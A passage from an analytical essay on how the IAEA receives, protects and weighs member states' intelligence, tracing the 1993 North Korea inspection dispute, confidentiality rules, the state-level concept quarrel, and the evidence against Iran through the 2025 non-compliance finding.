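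The officials also made the case sound a little firmer than it was. Brookings reports that some of North Korea's explanations for smaller discrepancies made sense, but the agency decided to "express certainty" about its analysis. It feared that North Korea would use any minor concession to attack the rest of the case. The main finding, that the declaration was wrong, did not depend on those points. Still, the board had to trust the agency's experts, so it had some claim to be told where they were mistaken.

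### From the Board to the Security Council

On 25 February the Board adopted a resolution without a vote. It decided that access to the two sites and to further information was "essential and urgent", which was the standard for demanding it without delay. Blix was to report back within a month. Fischer's history gives North Korea three months to comply, but the text of the resolution, reprinted in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), gives it one month.

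China had to be won over, and according to Brookings it obtained the month's delay, which would let North Korea comply after Team Spirit, a large American and South Korean military exercise. China also secured softer wording. The resolution's preamble mentions that Blix had made his request under the articles on special inspections, but the demands use only the word "access".

North Korea replied on 10 March that it could not consider receiving inspectors during Team Spirit, which had led it to declare a "state of semi-war". On 12 March it gave three months' notice of its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board met again on 18 March and, still without a vote, confirmed that the safeguards agreement remained in force. It also declared full confidence in the impartiality of Blix and his staff.

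On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance. It also found that the agency was "not able to verify" that no nuclear material had gone to weapons, and it reported both findings to the Security Council. China and Libya voted against, so this time the Board did not act by consensus. On 11 May the Council called on North Korea to comply, by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining.

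The agency's documents from the time show that North Korea gave notice of its withdrawal before the Board referred the matter to the Security Council. Berry (1995), in *North Korea's Nuclear Program*, instead puts a first Security Council vote in mid-March, before the withdrawal, which would suggest that North Korea withdrew in response to the Council.

### What the samples showed and what the pictures added

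The samples showed that North Korea's declaration was wrong, and the agency could have reached that conclusion without satellite images. They also satisfied the legal test for a special inspection. The Board's February resolution refers to inconsistencies found by inspections and "sample analysis" but does not mention satellites. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that Blix still attributed the suspicion to samples of nuclear waste in November 1993.

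But the samples did not show the agency where to look. The pictures showed two places where the missing waste might be, which turned a general complaint about accounting into a specific demand that North Korea had to accept or refuse. They also suggested deceit. Blix told the Security Council that many states make honest mistakes in their first nuclear inventory, but shrubs planted on a waste store are harder to explain as a mistake.

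Fischer writes that the images were good enough to convince the Board that the two sites were probably waste stores, and Perricos recalls that seeing them "was enough" for it to approve the request. The Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* argues that inspections did more than American satellites to narrow the uncertainty about North Korea's nuclear activities. These accounts emphasize different evidence, but they are compatible because the first two are about persuading governments and the third is about finding out how much plutonium there was. The images did not help measure that quantity, which would have required samples from the two sites.

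The Board would probably have asked for more information on the strength of the samples alone, but it seems much less likely that it would have demanded entry to two supposedly military buildings. The pictures alone would have left the Board with an American accusation and a North Korean denial. When North Korea objected in January to the use of third-party information, the agency answered that its samples had already raised doubts and that, given those doubts, it could not ignore what it knew about the sites.

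### Why a sequence persuades

No single picture would have shown very much, but anyone comparing two pictures can see that a structure has disappeared, and the landmarks around it help to show that the place is the same. A photograph of the older site taken in 1993 would have shown earth and young trees. One taken before the autumn of 1992 would have shown a layout that meant something to people who knew Soviet waste stores but very little to an ambassador. The photographs of Cuba had also been hard for non-experts to interpret.

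The change itself was also evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a Board member starts by giving the older site a one in three chance of holding nuclear waste, or odds of 1 to 2. If a waste store is four times as likely as anything else to have that layout, the early picture raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. Suppose also that North Korea would be ten times as likely to bury the site if it held waste. The later pictures then raise the odds to 20 to 1, or about 95%.

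The figure of ten is the weak point in this reasoning. North Korea said the sites were military, and armies camouflage things for reasons unrelated to plutonium. If a secret military store were half as likely as a waste store to be buried in this way, the later pictures would raise the odds only to 4 to 1, or 80%. The timing helps the agency's case, because the burial took place while the agency was asking about missing waste. So does another waste store across the road, which Brookings suggests North Korea had built as a decoy.

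A sequence of images gives less protection against a charge of forgery, since a government able to fake one could presumably fake several. The agency could check some of the evidence itself, because its officials had been inside Building 500 and it knew the Tuwaitha site at first hand. The board members had to trust the United States on the rest or wait for an inspection.

### What it cost

North Korea's withdrawal statement said that the United States had fabricated the intelligence, and that accepting the inspection would "legitimize the espionage acts" of a hostile belligerent. It also said that if North Korea opened one military site, the Americans would demand another. A year later, in the IAEA's *Communication Dated 20 April 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994), North Korea added the legal argument that nothing in the IAEA's Statute or the safeguards agreement allows the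 agency to use a third country's intelligence. It also accused agency officials of passing confidential inspection results to the United States and its allies.

The charge of forgery is the least convincing of these, because North Korea was refusing the visit that could have proved it. Blix had offered to discuss arrangements to protect any military secrets at the sites. The legal argument depends on reading a lack of express permission as a ban, although the Statute encourages members to supply helpful information and does not exclude intelligence. The complaint about bias is stronger. The United States had no peace treaty with North Korea and was rehearsing for war on its border. It had also supplied the pictures, helped to evaluate the samples and sat on the Board that judged the result. A government in North Korea's position could resent all this whether or not it was hiding plutonium.

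It is hard to say how far the intelligence drove North Korea to withdraw. In its letter of 16 March, North Korea called the agency's partiality "one of the major reasons", but also blamed the American nuclear threat. Berry reports that some experts at the time attributed the decision to North Korea's shock at how much the inspectors could detect, while others thought that Kim Jong Il, the leader's son and heir, wanted to impress his own army.

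There is little evidence that showing the pictures changed how North Korea hid things, though successful concealment would leave little evidence. North Korea evidently knew about the satellites already, since it had removed a road and planted trees, which are mainly precautions against being seen from above. Commercial satellites had also photographed Yongbyon in 1986 and 1990, as Doyle reported in the *Independent*. North Korea may have learned that the United States kept its old pictures, and that a building therefore has to be covered before digging starts, not after it is finished. But this looks like the situation in which Carnegie and Carson expect disclosure to do little harm, because the target already knows the method.

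North Korea did adapt to the sampling. In March 1994 it refused to let inspectors wipe surfaces around the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium, saying the agency would only use the results to allege more "inconsistencies". That May it unloaded the fuel from its reactor so hastily, Fischer writes, that it became almost impossible to reconstruct the fuel's history. The inspectors' sampling had given away more than the satellite images had, and North Korea could block it by refusing permission.

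The agency therefore bore much of the burden of the confrontation, even though the United States had risked exposing its source. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, a day before it was due to take effect, but did not restore normal inspections. In August it admitted inspectors on the understanding that they would only change tapes and batteries in their surveillance equipment. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993) records that in September North Korea demanded an apology for a dispute based on "false information from the third country".

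In return, the United States had obtained a finding of non-compliance and the Security Council's support, but no access to either site. In October 1994 it signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two modern reactors. The agreement delayed inspection of the two sites until much of the reactor project was complete, which Fischer took to mean at least five years. He concluded that the United States had decided to accept not knowing how much plutonium the country had already made, as long as North Korea made no more.

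The inspection never took place. The older site was mostly left alone for three decades, apart from occasional farming. In March 2023 new digging began to expose the outline of the buried structure, and 38 North warned that North Korea might be about to demolish or build over it.

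## How does an inspection body protect and check what it is given?

When IAEA staff showed the Board American pictures of North Korea in February 1993, the agency had been receiving other governments' intelligence regularly for less than two years. It has since developed rules and staff for handling such material. The supplying government wants as few people as possible to see its evidence, but checking it may take a chemist, an imagery analyst and someone who knows the accused country's industry. The agency has to involve enough people to catch a mistake or a forgery, but not so many that governments stop sharing.

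### Who may see it

Suppose a government gives the agency two photographs and a purchase order suggesting that a member state is making centrifuge parts in an undeclared workshop. The agency publishes very little about how its officials receive and store such a file. It does publish general confidentiality rules, but they are meant mainly to protect the states under inspection.

One of the oldest rules, in a 1960s safeguards document reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), bars staff from disclosing confidential information they learn through safeguards work. They may share it only with the Director General and with colleagues he authorises because their duties require it. The 1972 model agreement also lets the agency give specific information to the Board, as far as its work requires. The Additional Protocol goes further by requiring the agency to keep a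 "stringent regime" for confidential information. This regime covers handling, terms of employment and breaches, and the Board approves and reviews it.

None of these rules gives the supplying government a say in who sees its evidence. If it wants a promise that nobody will copy a photograph or show it to the Board, it has to get one from the Director General and trust him to keep it. This may be why Carnegie and Carson stress personal relationships between national leaders and the heads of secretariats. They also describe how an organisation keeps information confidential by grading documents by sensitivity, limiting access to each grade, locking up paper, encrypting electronic files and punishing staff who leak. They conclude that protection at bodies such as the IAEA is often surprisingly robust. Their research included interviews with officials, who have some reason to speak well of their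 own security, although frequent leaks would be hard to hide.

The IAEA has applied similar caution to new software. Its Director General reports in *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) that the safeguards department has introduced a chatbot that runs offline on the agency's premises to keep its data private.

The OPCW's rules are more detailed. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality, and the organisation sorts information into three grades: restricted, protected and highly protected. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave, and the Director-General can waive their legal immunity after a serious breach. A state also receives 30 days' notice before an employee gets access to confidential information about activities on its territory.

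These rules fit a chemical company's trade secrets better than they fit intelligence. Under the annex, a state can designate information as confidential if it both came from that state and concerns that state. A government reporting on its neighbour does not meet that test, so it depends on the Director-General to decide that a leak would do harm. An accused state could also learn from the required notice which employees were about to study it.

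### From single plants to whole countries

The IAEA could not have made much use of the purchase order before 1991, because it evaluated each declared plant separately. Laura Rockwood, who worked in the agency's legal office until 2013, explains in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the agency did this out of habit and that the law did not limit it to this approach. Inspectors checked that nobody was secretly making nuclear material inside a declared reactor, but they did not look for material elsewhere in the country. An order for centrifuge parts that matched no declared plant therefore did not clearly belong in any of the agency's evaluations.

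The discovery of Iraq's hidden programme changed this. By September 1992, Blix had made detecting undeclared activities and getting access to them the main aim of reform, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992). At the end of 1993, the staff began Programme 93+2 at the Board's request, naming it after its starting year and the two years they expected it to take.

They presented their proposals in 1995. Some needed no new legal authority, and Rockwood thinks the most significant of these was the decision to evaluate all the information about a state together. Others required new rights of access and became the Additional Protocol in 1997.

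The benefit comes from combining facts that mean little separately. An order for strong steel tubes has many innocent explanations. It looks more suspicious if the same state has recently hired a centrifuge engineer and dust from one of its laboratories contains undeclared enriched uranium. Before the reform, different people might have held these facts in files on different plants, but now one group of analysts can consider them together.

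The reform also affected how often inspectors visit. The agency can reduce routine inspections if it concludes that a state's declarations are complete as well as correct, a finding it calls the "broader conclusion" and draws only for states with an Additional Protocol. Rockwood gives the example of an ordinary power reactor that inspectors might visit once a year instead of four times. A tip can matter to a state even if the agency never accuses it of anything, because an unresolved doubt may delay the broader conclusion and the reduction in inspections.

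### Checking a tip

A state evaluation group, made up of safeguards staff with suitable expertise, would consider the workshop. According to the IAEA, the group works out the technical routes by which the state could obtain material for a weapon. It sorts them by whether they would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. The agency pays most attention to short routes and the most sensitive materials. For the workshop, the group could ask whether the state can build centrifuges and what else it would need to enrich uranium.

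The agency can then compare the tip with what it already has, including the state's declarations, inspection results, trade data and satellite pictures. Staff can select commercial pictures directly from a supplier's online catalogue, so they can examine the workshop without showing anyone the photographs they received. Some satellites use radar, which works through cloud. But a satellite shows the roof of a building, and a centrifuge workshop can look much like any other small factory.

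Samples are better evidence because they show what people have handled. The agency has its own laboratories near Vienna and uses a network of 26 qualified laboratories, some of them in the United States, Russia and China. It regularly compares their results, which partly answers the complaint of American influence that North Korea could make in 1993. However, inspectors can take samples only where the state lets them in, so the best test of a tip about a closed site may have to wait.

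Authenticity is especially hard to check. Hibbs (2012), in *Intel Inside*, points out that when the agency doubts an open database, it can ask the people who run it. A government, by contrast, may degrade a photograph before handing it over, which makes it harder to authenticate. For example, blurring may hide how sharp the camera is but may also remove the small shadows an analyst would use to check the date.

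Source protection also makes it harder to tell whether two reports are independent. Suppose the group thinks at first that there is a 20% chance the workshop exists, or odds of 1 to 4. Two governments then report it, and each report is three times as likely if the workshop exists as if it does not. If the reports are independent, they raise the odds to 9 to 4, or about 69%. If both governments heard the story from the same defector, the second report adds nothing, and the odds rise only to 3 to 4, or about 43%. Neither government will want to name its source, so the group may not know which figure is right.

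No published rule sets how much corroboration the agency needs before it questions a state. Under the Additional Protocol, the agency must normally let the state explain an inconsistency before asking to visit a site because of it, and may not draw a conclusion until the state has had that chance. The agency can therefore ask a question on weaker evidence than it would need for an accusation. This seems sensible, since the state's answer may be the best available check, but a state may regard even a question as an accusation.

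The agency has looked for supporting evidence before making serious allegations. In North Korea it had its own samples. When it set out its case about Iran in November 2011, it called the information credible overall because it came from many independent sources, including the agency's own work and Iran itself, and was consistent about technical details, dates, and the people and organisations involved. These tests are reasonable, though a careful forger would try to pass them, and they are more convincing if the agency can be sure the sources are independent.

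### Does better protection bring in more intelligence?

Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested whether governments share more intelligence with the IAEA when the agency can protect it. They collected new data on these disclosures and analysed every case of nuclear proliferation they identified. They found that strengthening the agency's ability to protect intelligence led to more sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

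The important reforms came in the early 1990s, so the test largely compares the years before and after them. The 14 countries in Carnegie and Carson's book divide unevenly between the two periods.

| When the case took place | Countries |
|---|---|
| Ended by 1991 | Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, India, Iraq, South Africa, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Began before 1991 and continued after it | Iran, Israel, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan |
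| Began after 1991 | Syria |

Only six of the countries provide evidence of what happened after the reforms. Two of those, Israel and Pakistan, never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the agency had no general right to look for undeclared sites there. The other four were all on bad terms with the United States. Repeated disclosures about the same country provide more data, but they are not independent tests of the theory. The direction of the result is plausible, but an estimate of its size from so few cases would be very uncertain.

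The number of suspected facilities is also an unreliable measure of success. It can fall because a government has given up or because it has learned to hide its work better. Sharing intelligence may raise the number at first by making more people suspicious. Some facilities also closed for reasons that had little to do with the agency's confidentiality. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007 before any government had told the IAEA about it, and Libya gave up its programme in 2003 after secret talks with the United States and Britain.

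The Cold War ended at about the same time as the agency's rules changed, and Carnegie and Carson treat this as a rival explanation. In the simple rule for disclosure, better protection lowers q, the chance of losing the source. The end of the Cold War may instead have raised ΔP, the extra chance that others would act, because the Security Council could agree more often. Governments would then have shared more with the IAEA even if its security had stayed the same.

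The shock of Iraq is perhaps a stronger rival explanation, because it could have caused both the reforms and the sharing. It convinced governments that inspectors needed their help, and the agency that it needed better ways to handle that help. The order of events supports this explanation, since governments began directing inspectors to sites in Iraq in the spring of 1991, several months before the agency's staff proposed a unit to assess such information. But Iraq had just lost a war and was under unusually strict Security Council demands, so governments may have taken risks there that they would not have taken elsewhere.

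Better commercial imagery is a weaker explanation for the early sharing, because the first commercial satellite able to show objects about a metre across was launched in 1999, more than six years after the Board saw the pictures of North Korea. Commercial imagery may explain some of what happened later. Once anyone could buy a sharp picture of a suspicious building, a government had less to lose by sharing its own, and a state had more reason to avoid building one in the open.

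Comparing allies with adversaries helps a little. If the shock of Iraq had just made governments more open with the agency, they should have shared more about their allies as well. *Secrets in Global Governance* distinguishes American allies from other countries, and *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of the book in *Ethics & International Affairs*, describes American sharing as directing the agency's attention to countries such as Iran. This fits the idea that governments share when they expect an incrimination benefit. It does not show that confidentiality led them to share, since the end of the Cold War could also have made it easier to act against adversaries.

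The most useful additional evidence comes from outside the nuclear field, where organisations changed their rules at other times. Carnegie and Carson describe how the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed procedures to protect confidential evidence. American officials then gave it intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević and other leaders. However, NATO was bombing Serbia when the tribunal indicted Milošević in May 1999, so the United States also had a new reason to want him charged. The book also studies international tribunals for trade and investment disputes, where the secrets belong mainly to companies. These cases make it less likely that a single event such as the end of the Cold War explains everything, though a company deciding whether to reveal its prices is in a different position from an agency protecting an informant.

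Carnegie and Carson also surveyed 106 international organisations and found that almost half had some kind of confidentiality process. This shows that such systems are common, but not how well they work, because a rule in a treaty counts even if the organisation does little to secure its files. *Briefly Noted* therefore calls for more research on how the systems differ, what they cost and whether some work better than others.

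The evidence makes it likely that protection encourages governments to share intelligence, because few would give valuable material to a body they expected to leak it. It is much less clear how many of governments' disclosures since 1991 depended on the reforms.

### The leaked graph

A confidentiality system controls the people inside the organisation. In late November 2012 the Associated Press published what it described as an Iranian document, a graph with calculations about the yield of a nuclear weapon. It attributed the leak to officials from "a country critical of Iran's atomic program" who wanted to strengthen the case for stopping the program. According to Hibbs, people in Vienna speculated that disgruntled Israeli or Western officials were trying to prevent negotiations with Iran, but nobody established who was responsible.

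Hibbs spoke to people likely to know and concluded that the IAEA had probably already seen the graph, and that its staff had discussed whether it was genuine. If he and the Associated Press were both right, the leak could have happened even if the agency followed its own rules, because those rules bind its staff but not the government that supplied the document or any other government with a copy.

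A government that supplies intelligence can still publish it later, which is a risk for the inspectors. If it thinks they are moving too slowly, it can take the case to a newspaper. The agency has little power to punish this. It could stop accepting material from that government, but only a few governments have much intelligence to offer.

The leak also left the agency unable to defend itself. Amano, the Director General, refused to confirm or deny that his staff knew of the graph, and Hibbs thought he was right to refuse. But this meant Amano could not say whether they had relied on it, doubted it or rejected it. Physicists soon noticed that some of the graph's figures did not agree with each other, and a reader might reasonably have wondered whether the rest of the agency's evidence was equally poor. If the staff had already found the error, confidentiality kept them from getting credit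 for it.

A few days later Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, told the Board that Western countries wanted "intelligence-driven safeguards" so that they could enter the national security affairs of developing countries without restriction.

### The quarrel over "intelligence-driven" safeguards

Soltanieh had taken the phrase from Russian diplomats, who for several years had been making a point by changing the word "information" in the agency's own term for its approach, "information-driven". At a closed Board meeting in June 2012, Russia objected that the state-level concept, which tailors inspections to each country, was discriminatory.

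Other governments raised different concerns at the General Conference that September. As Hibbs reports, Argentina and Brazil had no Additional Protocol, and seem to have feared that the agency would use the concept to seek access they had never agreed to. Several governments asked how the agency would choose the "state-specific factors" that shaped its plan for each country. At a treaty meeting in April, one European government had suggested that the agency consider whether a country was a democracy, but the proposal was dropped. The secretariat maintained that it alone decided how to carry out safeguards, while Russia wanted the Board to approve further changes.

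Russia's motives were probably mixed. It had supported the reforms since 1995, and as a recognised nuclear-weapon state it has no comprehensive safeguards agreement. Hibbs connects the reversal to President Putin's tougher foreign policy and to two embarrassments over Iran. Intelligence had implicated a former Soviet weapons scientist in Iran's work, and the plant near Qom had surprised Russia.

The complaint still has some force. A government chooses which intelligence to supply, and Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that this lets it influence which countries the agency examines. Perfect vetting would not correct the problem, because the agency can check only the tips it receives. *Briefly Noted* contrasts the close scrutiny of Iran with the lighter scrutiny of Pakistan, an American ally. The comparison is not quite fair, because Iran accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material and Pakistan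 did not. A better test would compare an ally and an adversary with the same safeguards obligations.

The agency's side answered mainly on legal grounds. Rockwood, who had been responsible for the agency's legal work on safeguards, argues in a piece for the Arms Control Association that the duty to look for undeclared material comes from the ordinary safeguards agreement, which covers all of a state's nuclear material. When governments negotiated the model text, they rejected a proposal to limit inspectors to the material a state had reported. The Board then confirmed the wider duty several times between 1991 and 1993, including in the case of North Korea.

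Some critics accepted that the agency could follow up signs of hidden activity but denied that it could go looking for them. Rockwood replies that the agency is unlikely to find anything if it does not look. Her argument is persuasive on the agency's right to use outside information, but it does less to answer the worry that the information comes mostly from one group of countries, which is about trust more than law.

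In August 2013 Amano gave the Board an 11-page explanation, which did not satisfy the critics. In 2014 the secretariat added a supplementary document of more than 150 paragraphs, which assured governments that the concept created no new rights or obligations and that the agency would apply it within each state's existing agreement. In September 2014 the Board took note of the document, neither approving nor rejecting it, and the General Conference welcomed the clarifications. Russia did not get the formal Board approval it had wanted, but the secretariat had to explain itself in much more detail than it had planned.

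The compromise was still in place in 2025. The General Conference had again welcomed the 2014 clarifications in 2024, and the IAEA repeated that its latest procedure did not change anyone's rights or obligations. Experts from countries including Russia and Brazil had helped with the methods behind it, and IAEA staff had explained it informally to 25 Board members. By the end of June 2025, the agency had used the new method to prepare or update its plans for 45 states.

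All 45 states have an Additional Protocol and have received the broader conclusion. The agency was still adapting the method for states without that conclusion, where it probably needs outside intelligence most. When it described how it analyses information, it named commercial satellite pictures and trade data but not intelligence from governments.

Outsiders also have little chance of checking how well the agency judges such intelligence. In the 1990s the secretariat proposed to release most Board documents after two years, except those about closed sessions and any others the Board chose to withhold. The National Security Archive's *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* quotes the proposal.

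## Can an accused state be asked to answer evidence it may not see?

An accused state has to answer during the investigation, when it may have seen very little of the evidence. Iran was in this position for years. From 2008 the IAEA asked it to explain documents about work on a nuclear warhead, but could not give it copies because the supplier had forbidden it. In 2018 Israel stole a second, much larger collection from a warehouse in Tehran. That collection helped lead inspectors to places where they could take samples, which gave Iran more definite evidence to answer.

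### Documents on a screen

In 2005 the IAEA learned of a collection of documents that a single member state had supplied, which it came to call the "alleged studies". The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) describes more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides and engineering drawings, and some videos. They covered three projects. One would have produced "green salt", a uranium compound used to make the gas that centrifuges enrich. Another tested high explosives and very fast detonators. In the third, engineers were redesigning the nose of the Shahab-3 missile to hold a new payload.

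The agency did not name the supplier, but Iran identified it as the United States. In a statement now online as Iran Watch's *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations*, Iran complained that the United States had not let the agency hand over the written documents. Iranian experts saw them only as a slide presentation, took notes and reviewed them in three days. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's Director General, confirmed the main point in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*. He told the governors that the agency had received much of the material only in electronic form and was "not authorized to provide copies to Iran".

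The supplier did not publish its reasons for projecting a page on a screen and refusing to hand it over, but it was probably worried that a copy could identify the leaker. Documents often exist in several versions, and one with a particular handwritten note or a missing page may have come from only one office. With a copy, the accused state's investigators could spend months comparing it with their own files, which would be much harder to do from notes. Unfortunately, the details that would identify a leaker could also expose a forger, who might have used a wrong file number or copied a signature from another letter.

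The agency was uncomfortable with the restriction but did not think it excused Iran from answering. In August 2008, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), it told Iran that it regretted being unable to provide copies of the documents. It also said that the documents were too detailed to ignore, especially as Iran had admitted that some of the information was accurate, and asked Iran to say which parts were true and which were invented. ElBaradei separately called on the states that had supplied the documents to let the agency share them. In its August 2009 report, the agency said that Iran had seen enough to give substantive answers, but that the suppliers should agree to share more because the restriction was making the investigation difficult.

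Sorting the true parts from the false is risky for the accused state. If it confirms a name or a workshop, the agency, and perhaps the government that supplied the documents, learns that this piece of intelligence was right. Iran objected that some answers would require access to secrets about its conventional missiles, and the agency offered to discuss ways of protecting them. People were at risk too. The 2011 report identified Mohsen Fakhrizadeh as the head of the suspected programme, and assassins killed him near Tehran in November 2020. The Security Council had already named him in 2007, so the agency did not expose him, but his death shows why even an innocent government might hesitate to confirm who had worked on what.

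### What the Board saw in 2008

At a closed briefing in Vienna on 25 February 2008, Olli Heinonen, the agency's head of safeguards, showed diplomats images, letters and diagrams from the collection. One chart of a warhead's flight showed it exploding about 600 metres above the ground, which would make little sense for ordinary explosives. In September he briefed the Board again and showed pictures of the work on the missile's nose.

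The agency was presenting another government's evidence to the Board, as it had with North Korea in 1993. But in 1993 it had found the central discrepancy in its own samples. In September 2008 it reported that it had detected no use of nuclear material in connection with the alleged studies. It had no information that Iran had designed or made the nuclear parts of a weapon, apart from a 15-page document on uranium metal that Iran had received from a smuggling network. The Board therefore depended much more on the documents than it had on the satellite pictures in 1993.

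Iran answered that the documents were forgeries. In May 2008 it gave the agency a 117-page written reply, which concentrated on faults of form and format. It accepted that some of the names of people, places and organisations were real. This admission helped the agency's case less than it may seem to, because a competent forger would also use real names.

Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009) describes one of the more specific disputes, over an ordinary business letter in the collection. Handwritten notes on the letter linked it to the missile work, but Iran produced the original, which had no notes. According to Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador, inspectors compared the two versions in Tehran in January 2008 and accepted that the original was genuine. Critics concluded that somebody had added the notes to incriminate Iran, but the agency concluded that the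 existence of a real letter connected the collection to Iran.

Neither conclusion quite follows. An official might have written on a photocopy and left the original unmarked, or a forger might have written on a stolen photocopy. To tell which happened, an examiner would want the annotated page itself and samples of the supposed writer's handwriting. Iran was best placed to supply the samples, but it had seen the collection only on a screen.

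The restriction also made Iran's denial hard for other governments to interpret. Suppose they begin 75% sure that some documents are genuine, which is odds of 3 to 1. Suppose too that an accused state with full copies has a 60% chance of proving an error if the documents are forged, and a 10% chance of appearing to prove one if they are genuine. If the state fails to show an error, the odds that the documents are genuine rise to 6.75 to 1, or about 87%. If it appears to prove one, the odds fall to 1 to 2, or about 33%.

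Suppose the state can only view slides, which cuts its chance of catching a forgery to 15%. If it finds no error, the odds rise only from 3 to 1 to about 3.2 to 1. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how a supplier that withholds copies loses the chance to have the accused try to refute the documents and fail. A supplier confident of its documents might overlook this loss.

### How the 2011 annex graded its evidence

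Amano, who had succeeded ElBaradei, attached a long annex on Iran's suspected weapons work to his report of November 2011. By then the alleged studies were only part of the evidence. More than ten member states had supplied information, including purchasing and financial records and details of people's travel. The agency had also questioned the state that supplied the alleged studies material several times about its forensic tests and underlying sources, in effect doing some of the cross-examination that Iran could not.

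The annex described the information as credible overall but did not rate each allegation separately. It gave the origin of each part, so a careful reader can see that some allegations were better supported than others.

| Allegation | Support described in the annex |
|---|---|
| Iran ran an organised programme until late 2003 | Several member states, Iran's own answers and the agency's research, with most details from the alleged studies |
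| A foreign explosives expert was in Iran from about 1996 to 2002 | Three separate routes, including the expert himself |
| Iran tested a large hemispherical explosive charge in 2003 | One member state, though the dimensions matched the missile documents |
| Iran experimented with a smaller version after 2003 | Two member states, which connected it with non-nuclear uses |

The charge in the third row matters because a bomb of this type uses explosives to squeeze a uranium core evenly from all sides. The agency confirmed for itself that such a design existed and which country it came from, but it had only one government's word that Iran had tested it.

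The *U.S. Statement to the IAEA on the Application of Safeguards* called the agency's briefing on the annex "thoroughly professional, and deeply unsettling." But Robert Kelley, an American engineer and former IAEA inspector, argued in early 2012 that very little of the evidence concerned the years after 2004, and that outsiders could not evaluate items that the agency attributed only to unnamed member states. He also thought the foreign expert might have gone to Iran, as the expert said, to help make tiny industrial diamonds with explosives.

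Kelley's point about the dates was well supported. The agency itself acknowledged that it had less information about events after 2003 and so understood them less well. His complaint about unnamed states is also fair, though it applies to almost any intelligence that an inspection body receives in confidence. He had less reason to doubt the earlier programme, for which the agency had more kinds of evidence. The graph leaked to the Associated Press a year later contained inconsistent figures, which gave critics another reason for suspicion.

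The agency gave its final assessment in December 2015, five months after Iran reached a nuclear deal with six other countries. It concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003 and had continued some activities later. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some technical skills, and it found no credible signs of the work after 2009. The Board then closed the matter, while Iran still denied ever having had a weapons programme.

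### The stolen archive

On the night of 31 January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in southern Tehran and took about half a tonne of paper and discs. Three months later Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, showed some of the material on television. He said it contained 55,000 pages and another 55,000 electronic files, and promised to share it with the IAEA. Israel gave material to the agency and to friendly governments, but the agency has published little about what it received or on what terms.

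Israel had less reason for secrecy than the supplier of the alleged studies, because Iran knew the files were gone and could work out what was in them. Israel had therefore incurred most of what Carnegie and Carson call the adaptation cost before Netanyahu said anything. It could even show some of the papers to outsiders. A Harvard group that saw a selection in January 2019 thought they were genuine, but Iran still called the archive a fabrication.

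The agency did not treat the archive as proof either. In September 2018 Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly about another warehouse, at Turquzabad on the edge of Tehran, which Israel had identified separately from the archive. He urged Amano to send inspectors there at once. Amano replied that the agency did not take any information at face value. The samples his inspectors took there in February 2019 contained particles of processed uranium, some of them slightly enriched or depleted.

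In early 2020 the agency asked to visit two more places. It suspected that Iran had processed uranium at Varamin, south-east of Tehran, and had prepared explosives tests at Marivan, near Abadeh. The 2011 annex had already mentioned explosives experiments "in the region of Marivan", based on information from a member state. Iran refused for several months, partly on the grounds that the questions came from papers that Israel claimed to have stolen. After the Board called on Iran to cooperate, it let inspectors in during August and September. They found processed uranium at both sites.

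The agency also had questions about Lavisan-Shian, a former research centre in Tehran. But Iran had cleared that site completely by early 2004, and the agency saw no value in another visit.

Iran could answer the samples better than the slides because it knew where inspectors had taken them and what the laboratories had found, and could investigate the same ground. It attributed the depleted uranium at Marivan to a mine that another country had helped to run there decades earlier. In 2023 the agency accepted this as a possible explanation and asked no more questions about the particles, although it still believed that Iran had carried out explosives tests at the site. Iran did not satisfy the agency about Turquzabad or Varamin, and eventually suggested that saboteurs had contaminated the sites. That would have required access to several guarded or abandoned places, and the right kinds of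 uranium for each.

### The finding of non-compliance

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), cites the agency's conclusion that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. It also accuses Iran of sanitising locations and repeatedly failing to give credible explanations for the uranium. The Board also found that the agency was "not able to verify" that no material had gone to weapons, but it put off reporting the matter to the Security Council.

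The resolution does not mention the archive, Israel or any intelligence. The Board's demand to North Korea in February 1993 similarly referred to samples but not to satellites. Leaving out the intelligence protected its suppliers and made the finding easier to defend, because governments that distrusted Israel could still trust the laboratory results.

However, the samples could not support everything in the resolution. They showed that uranium had been at Turquzabad, but not where it went when Iran emptied the warehouse in 2018. The Board also noted the agency's conclusion that the three sites had belonged to an organised secret programme. The agency could not tell from dust who was in charge of a building or what they intended, so it based this conclusion partly on documents and Iran's own statements. It had no fresh samples from Lavisan-Shian, and the resolution asked Iran to explain particles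 at only two sites.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and other targets the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran's foreign ministry accused Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, of making the agency a partner in the aggression. The timing makes the charge understandable, but Netanyahu said he had ordered the operation the previous November. The resolution may have made the attack easier to justify, but it is much harder to argue that Israel would have held back without it.

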